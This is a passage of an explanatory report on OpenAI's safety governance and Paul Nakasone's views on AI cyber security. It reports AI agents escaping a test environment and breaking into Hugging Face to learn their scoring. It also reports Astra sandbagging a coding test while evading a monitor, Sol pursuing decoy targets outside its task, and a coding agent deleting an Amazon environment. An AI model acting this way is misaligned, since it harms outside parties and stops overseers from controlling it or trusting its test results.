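The evidence on Astra's safety was mixed. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol went after decoy targets outside its task in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

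However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor. When researchers told it to do badly on a coding test and avoid detection, one layer of OpenAI's monitoring caught it only about 2% of the time. OpenAI wrote in the system card that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Researchers had instructed Astra to misbehave in most of these tests, but the results still matter for a release decision, which depends on tests that a model could deliberately fail.

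OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra only to selected organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It limited the most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

Under the framework, Altman or a person he had chosen was responsible for weighing all this and accepting the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, also commits it to record why it considers such risks acceptable, drawing on the advisory group's recommendations.

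The SSC's approval of Astra is inferred rather than documented. In both of its main release statements, OpenAI wrote only that "we" had judged the safeguards sufficient, and did not mention the committee. In September 2024, by contrast, it said that the SSC had reviewed the safety tests for an earlier model, o1. The committee probably reviewed Astra too, since OpenAI has promised to brief it on every major release. But after a briefing, the committee may have let the decision stand without voting to approve it.

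Later that month OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes delay a product for safety reasons, but the SSC may not have forced the delay, because managers can withhold a model themselves. When O'Brien asked Kolter in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, Kolter declined to answer, citing confidentiality.

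### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that the agents broke in to get the answers to the test. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated and concluded in August that they probably did so mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

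An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", as quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

Much less is known about what the committee did beforehand. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin. Staff reportedly gave warnings before the break-in, but it is unclear whether any reached the SSC, or whether the committee ever asked which models OpenAI was monitoring.

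The power to stop a release would not have prevented the damage, because the agents caused it during internal testing. But the SSC also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so the problem fell within its remit. The 2025 framework already required protection against misbehaving models in "large-scale internal deployment" once OpenAI rated a model High for hacking, as it first did in February 2026. OpenAI could argue that a test is not a deployment, in which case this requirement did not cover the testing during which the agents got out.

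OpenAI responded with new monitoring that checks every token, or small piece of text, that a model produces and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs. OpenAI now requires it whenever it uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models at least as capable as Sol. The committee may have pushed for this, or managers may have acted on their own.

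### The NSA's request on cryptography

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and its rival Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. Under the request, any further work would go to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' AI models had found weaknesses in cryptography, which the companies had reported to the government. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

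This is close to what Nakasone's critics feared, with the NSA asking a favour of a company that has a former NSA director on its board. OpenAI's public answer doesn't suggest that it simply does what the agency wants, though it may have agreed to more in private. It is not known whether the SSC discussed the request.

Nakasone would be unusually well placed to judge a request from the NSA, because he ran the agency, which both makes and breaks codes. He might also be too sympathetic to his old employer. When Christiano joined the board, the OpenAI Foundation said he would step aside from OpenAI matters at the government AI testing centre he still advises. Nakasone had already left government when he joined, so he had no post to step aside from, but OpenAI could still say whether he takes part when the NSA asks the company for something.

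## What does he say about AI security, and how well does it hold up?

Since leaving government, Nakasone has argued that the United States is falling behind China in cyberspace, that intruders now move too fast for old defensive routines, that AI gives defenders a temporary advantage, and that defence must be continuous. The evidence is strongest for his point about speed. It is weakest for his claim that AI temporarily favours defenders, because several experienced security leaders, including one who said so at a summit held by Nakasone's institute, think attackers will benefit first.

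### China and DeepSeek

On 22 February 2025, Nakasone told the DistrictCon security conference in Washington that the United States was falling "increasingly behind" its adversaries, according to CyberScoop's *Former NSA, Cyber Command chief Paul Nakasone says U.S. falling behind*. A month later, he told The Record that China "has eclipsed all of our adversaries" (*Gen. Paul Nakasone says China is now our biggest cyber threat*).

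His evidence was two Chinese hacking campaigns, which Western researchers call Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon:

- **Volt Typhoon** got into American infrastructure, including the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, a town of about 10,000 people. Nakasone argued that a water system holds no intelligence worth stealing, so the hackers must want the ability to cause havoc in a future crisis.
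- **Salt Typhoon** broke into telecoms companies to spy. Nakasone suggested that the hackers targeted the FBI and the Justice Department to learn which suspected Chinese spies the Americans were watching. He also said they used large language models to pick out targets, but gave no evidence for this.

His reading of Volt Typhoon is sound, and US security agencies reached the same conclusion in 2024. But public evidence isn't enough to judge whether the US is "falling behind", because it covers the Chinese intrusions the US has found but not American operations in China, which are secret.

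The campaigns are better evidence that American defences are poor. Nakasone said that attackers can exploit a newly patched flaw within five days, while businesses take almost six months on average to find an intruder and another two months to remove it. Estimates of the time taken to find an intruder vary widely, and the security firm Mandiant put the median at 11 days for 2024.

The timing is also awkward, because Volt Typhoon was active by 2021, when Nakasone ran both the NSA and Cyber Command and persistent engagement was already the doctrine. He told CyberScoop that the country needs more offensive operations, though not only those. Lori Reynolds, a retired general who led the Marine Corps' cyber force, was more doubtful at Vanderbilt's April 2026 summit. Sabin (2026) reported in *Future of Cybersecurity* her view that persistent engagement is "insufficient by itself", because AI will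 strain a model built around a few sophisticated adversaries.

Whether China is the chief threat depends on the kind of harm. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported that activity linked to China rose 38% in 2025, while incidents linked to North Korea rose more than 130%. One North Korean group stole $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency, the largest theft on record. Nakasone focuses on what China could do in a war, which makes sense for a former commander, but a hospital or a bank may reasonably worry more about criminals.

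Nakasone is also wary of Chinese AI. When The Record's interviewer said that DeepSeek's models seemed to lack safeguards, he said this concerned him, but he talked mostly about data. He doesn't use DeepSeek because he doesn't know where it stores his data or what it might do with them. That is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's own app, but an organisation can run the downloadable models on its own computers without sending anything to China, although the weak safeguards remain.

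Nakasone's old command is more flexible about which models it uses. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, told Sabin that it was building systems that could switch between models, in case its operators wanted "an open-source made-in-China model". Nakasone also has an interest here, since DeepSeek competes with OpenAI.

### Breakout time and the 1-10-60 rule

On 6 October 2026, at a conference held by the security company VulnCheck, Nakasone said that AI had sharply cut the time defenders have to respond. He said "we're well past" the old "1-10-60" rule of thumb, under which defenders should take one minute to notice an intrusion, ten minutes to work out what to do and 60 minutes to do it.

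He compared the rule with CrowdStrike's figures for breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to others in the network. The average in 2025 was 29 minutes. Breakout matters because one infected laptop is a small problem, but an intruder who reaches the servers can steal or lock up almost everything. Otto, who reported the talk, called breakout time "dwell time", but dwell time is how long an intruder stays in a network before anyone notices.

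If the rule's clock starts at the break-in, the race looks like this:

| Time since break-in | Defender who meets the rule | Intruder in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 seconds | Hasn't noticed yet | Fastest recorded breakout |
| 1 minute | Notices | |
| 4 minutes | Is investigating | Had begun stealing data in one case |
| 10 minutes | Knows what to do | |
| 29 minutes | Is still removing the intruder | Average breakout |
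| 60 minutes | Finishes | |

A defender who follows the rule perfectly therefore finishes 31 minutes after the average intruder. To match that intruder's time, the defender would have to cut the last step from 50 minutes to 19. Even the first step would come too late against the fastest intruder.

So Nakasone is right that the rule is out of date, but AI may not be the main reason. CrowdStrike, which sells defences against fast attacks, says intruders were 65% faster in 2025 than in 2024. That implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024, already under an hour. CrowdStrike blames AI for the acceleration, but it also says that intruders increasingly work through trusted accounts, and someone who logs in with a stolen password can move quickly without AI.

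The 29-minute average covers only criminals, whereas Nakasone's main concern is states. He said that in 2018 adversaries took hours to break out. CrowdStrike's average for that year, a little over four and a half hours, supports him, but its figure for Russian state hackers was under 19 minutes. The best attackers could beat the rule long before today's AI, and the main change is that ordinary criminals now can too.

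The practical lesson is to automate the first response. Software can cut a suspicious machine off from the network in seconds, and a person can then investigate. But the software will sometimes cut off a machine that a hospital or factory needs.

### The defender's window

Nakasone has changed his mind about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. He told The Record that when he left the NSA he was "convinced that this was going to be an offensive tool". By March 2025 he thought "the jury's out", partly because he believed AI had worked better for defence than offence in recent elections. In October 2026 he said there was "a defender's window right now", because adversaries had not yet made full use of AI against critical infrastructure and other sensitive targets.

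The phrase was already in use at OpenAI. Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, published a blog post called *The Defender's Window* in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. This seems to be the phrase's earliest prominent use. Brockman argued that companies could make the internet "more secure than it has ever been" if they acted fast. On 27 August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, used almost the same phrase in an open letter (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*).

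In his report of Nakasone's October talk, Otto links the phrase to a 1 October Washington Post opinion article on how government can work with companies on AI and cyber security, but doesn't say who wrote the article. On 21 October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* defined the window as a "brief period" in which AI can give defenders a "potentially temporary advantage".

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* gives two main reasons to think AI might favour defenders first. Defenders can show an AI agent their own source code, which outsiders usually can't see. They can also use the strongest models before similar ones become freely available. In 2026, OpenAI began limiting its models' most advanced hacking abilities to trusted defenders, while attackers often have to rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

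Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, adds reasons that don't depend on OpenAI. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check software before releasing it. He also argues that skilled attackers have less to gain from AI because they can already break into almost any organisation. But he reaches the opposite conclusion about access. Since attackers have open-weight models anyway, he thinks companies should make their strongest cyber models widely available and monitor them for abuse, instead of reserving them for approved users.

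The window may also be very short. Brockman wrote that open-weight models were only a few months behind the best. Soon after President Trump's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI, ThreatBeat, a security publication, estimated that defenders had three to five months before foreign adversaries were likely to use comparable abilities at scale. On that estimate, the window would close between September and November, so it may have had only weeks left when Nakasone described it.

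Other security leaders doubt that defenders have the advantage at all. For *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (March 2026), Otto interviewed Kevin Mandia, the founder of Mandiant; Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies; and Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of Cyber Command. They said AI was finding flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. Mandia called the next year or two "a perfect storm for offense", and Stamos said AI companies had a backlog of thousands of flaws that they lacked the capacity to check or repair.

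Brockman had described a window for defenders, but a month later, at Vanderbilt's summit, Mandia predicted "a near-term window where offense is uniquely advantaged, period". Mandia has a commercial interest too, since his new company, Armadin, sells AI security.

Both camps think AI makes flaws easier to find, and both expect a difficult period. They disagree about whether defenders can use their head start to fix those flaws. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. According to CrowdStrike, attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before they were publicly disclosed.

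OpenAI's own repairs show that a head start can be useful, but that using it takes a lot of work. The company put more than 250 people on a security sprint and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Its agents also produced many useless reports. About 37% of the findings were duplicates, and the agents could reproduce only 19.5% in a running system. Later checks found that some approved fixes had not yet reached all the machines that needed them.

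Few organisations have a staff like OpenAI's, and many don't control their own software. A small utility like Littleton's typically has to wait for its suppliers to issue a fix, then find someone to install it. General Timothy Haugh, who succeeded Nakasone at the NSA and Cyber Command, said at the Vanderbilt summit that organisations with few resources would suffer most. The defender's window is therefore plausible for large technology companies, but much less so for the critical infrastructure that Nakasone wants to protect.

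The argument also helps OpenAI sell its products. A company that believes it has a few months to act has a strong reason to buy an AI security tool now, and OpenAI offers one through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and others. The subsidy would help some of the organisations with the least money, and some recipients may later become paying customers. Listeners should take Nakasone's seat on OpenAI's board into account when he talks about how long companies have to act, though it doesn't make him wrong.

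### Continuous defence

Nakasone wants defenders to work the way Cyber Command does under persistent engagement. He told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2026) in February that defenders should improve their code and defences "not once, but all the time". This advice follows from the evidence on speed, because if AI can find new flaws every week, a yearly security review leaves an organisation exposed for most of the year.

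In The Record, Nakasone called for "radical partnerships" between government, which has intelligence about attackers; companies, which run most networks; and universities, which have unused expertise. *Dominating the Digital Space* (2025), a later paper from the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security, makes a stronger version of this case. It describes the United States as being in a "continuous confrontation" and compares the strategic scope of the effort needed to that of mobilisation for the Second World War.

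The wartime comparison conveys urgency but doesn't address who pays. Haugh thinks the weakest sectors will need federal help, and asked whether the agencies responsible could produce a plan that Congress would fund.

Estonia, which has faced a much larger adversary since a national-scale cyberattack in 2007, offers a different approach. In *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026) argue that AI has shifted the economics of cyberattacks in the attacker's favour, so a small country can't win by matching what attackers spend. They want governments to choose the services that must not fail, protect those first and keep other breaches from becoming national crises. They also favour automated defence, but are more willing than Nakasone to plan for attacks that succeed.

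Continuous defence raises the question of how much software should do without human approval. Mandia expects AI agents to do most of the work for both attackers and defenders within five years. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, told Axios that people must still review what agents do, so that someone can explain each decision. As a reason for caution, the newsletter cited an AI coding agent that took part of Amazon's cloud service offline for 13 hours in December 2025 after deciding to "delete and recreate the environment".

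Nakasone has left partly open the question of when a person must approve an AI's actions. He told The Record that it was "perhaps not" acceptable for AI to decide on a lethal strike, but asked whether a person must always approve its searches for flaws or its repairs. He also said that Pentagon policy always keeps a human in the loop for lethal targeting. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is looser, and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

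His other business interests matter here because constant defence requires ongoing spending. He is a strategic adviser to the board of Accrete, an AI company that works against hostile influence campaigns, according to Edwards. Accrete could benefit from public concern about systems like the one in the GoLaxy Documents. He also has a post at WitnessAI, which sells software that controls how companies use AI. The Nakasone Group offers private cyber defence, and its chief executive is Brett Goldstein, who leads the institute's work on GoLaxy. Still, Nakasone was already urging constant action and close work with companies as a serving general, so these jobs didn't create his views.

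### The NSA and its workforce

Nakasone applies the same argument to his old agency. At the October conference he said it was "hard to imagine" the NSA not changing when the world had changed so much. He supported its reorganisation only conditionally, because he thought the result would depend on "how you implement the change". That is sensible, but it doesn't help much in judging the plan, since he didn't say what good implementation would look like.

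He was more specific about staff. Otto reported his figures for the government's national security workforce:

- The average age is 47.
- Half are over 50.
- 10% are under 30.
- 13.5% could retire immediately.

These figures support his warning that the government could quickly lose a lot of experience. They don't show that security agencies are unusual, because the average age of all federal employees is also about 47, and they aren't specific to the NSA.

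Nakasone also wants the government to show its workers that it values them, and complained that critics dismiss public service as a job for people who "can't get jobs on the outside". Pay may matter more than appreciation, and DefenseScoop had reported a week earlier that federal cyber security employees could face significant pay cuts.

AI complicates the argument about talent. Nakasone told The Record that intelligence agencies will need fewer linguists because machine translation has improved so much. If AI does more of the NSA's work, the agency may need fewer people overall but depend more on those who can tell when the AI is wrong. Many of those people are experienced staff who could soon retire.

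He has been careful in criticising the administration that makes these decisions. In February 2025 he declined to fault President Trump's removal of senior military officers, saying that a president "gets to choose" a military adviser. A month later he said there was probably a better way to cut staff than dismissing recent hires as a group. He was firmer about members of Elon Musk's cost-cutting team who were reportedly using AI tools inside government systems. He warned that skipping the normal security checks could give adversaries a way in.

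### Loss of control and regulation

In his main talks and interviews, Nakasone treats AI mostly as something that people use, well or badly. He foresaw part of what happened in 2026. At DistrictCon he asked how soon an AI agent would be able to move through a network, adapt to it, evade its defences and choose its own targets. Seventeen months later, OpenAI's agents did much of this when they broke into Hugging Face. But he was describing a weapon that someone launches on purpose, and nobody had told those agents to attack Hugging Face.

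Otto's report of the October 2026 talk contains nothing from Nakasone about that incident. In March 2025, he told The Record that OpenAI had done "a very good job" of making sure the models it released were safe and well tested. The agents that broke out were still in testing, so the incident doesn't directly contradict him, but it does cast doubt on OpenAI's testing.

Nakasone has called for a national AI strategy covering data, energy, semiconductors and talent. That is mainly a plan for building AI faster than China. OpenAI goes further on regulation in its October paper, saying governments should require AI developers, and the companies that run or use their models, to secure the systems they control. This is the company's position and may not be his own.

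Paul Christiano's statement on joining the OpenAI Foundation's board was mainly about the danger that people permanently lose control of AI, while Nakasone's best-known remarks are about China, criminals and the government's ability to keep up. This difference may come from their careers, or from what interviewers ask a former spy chief, and it doesn't show how likely Nakasone thinks a loss of control is.
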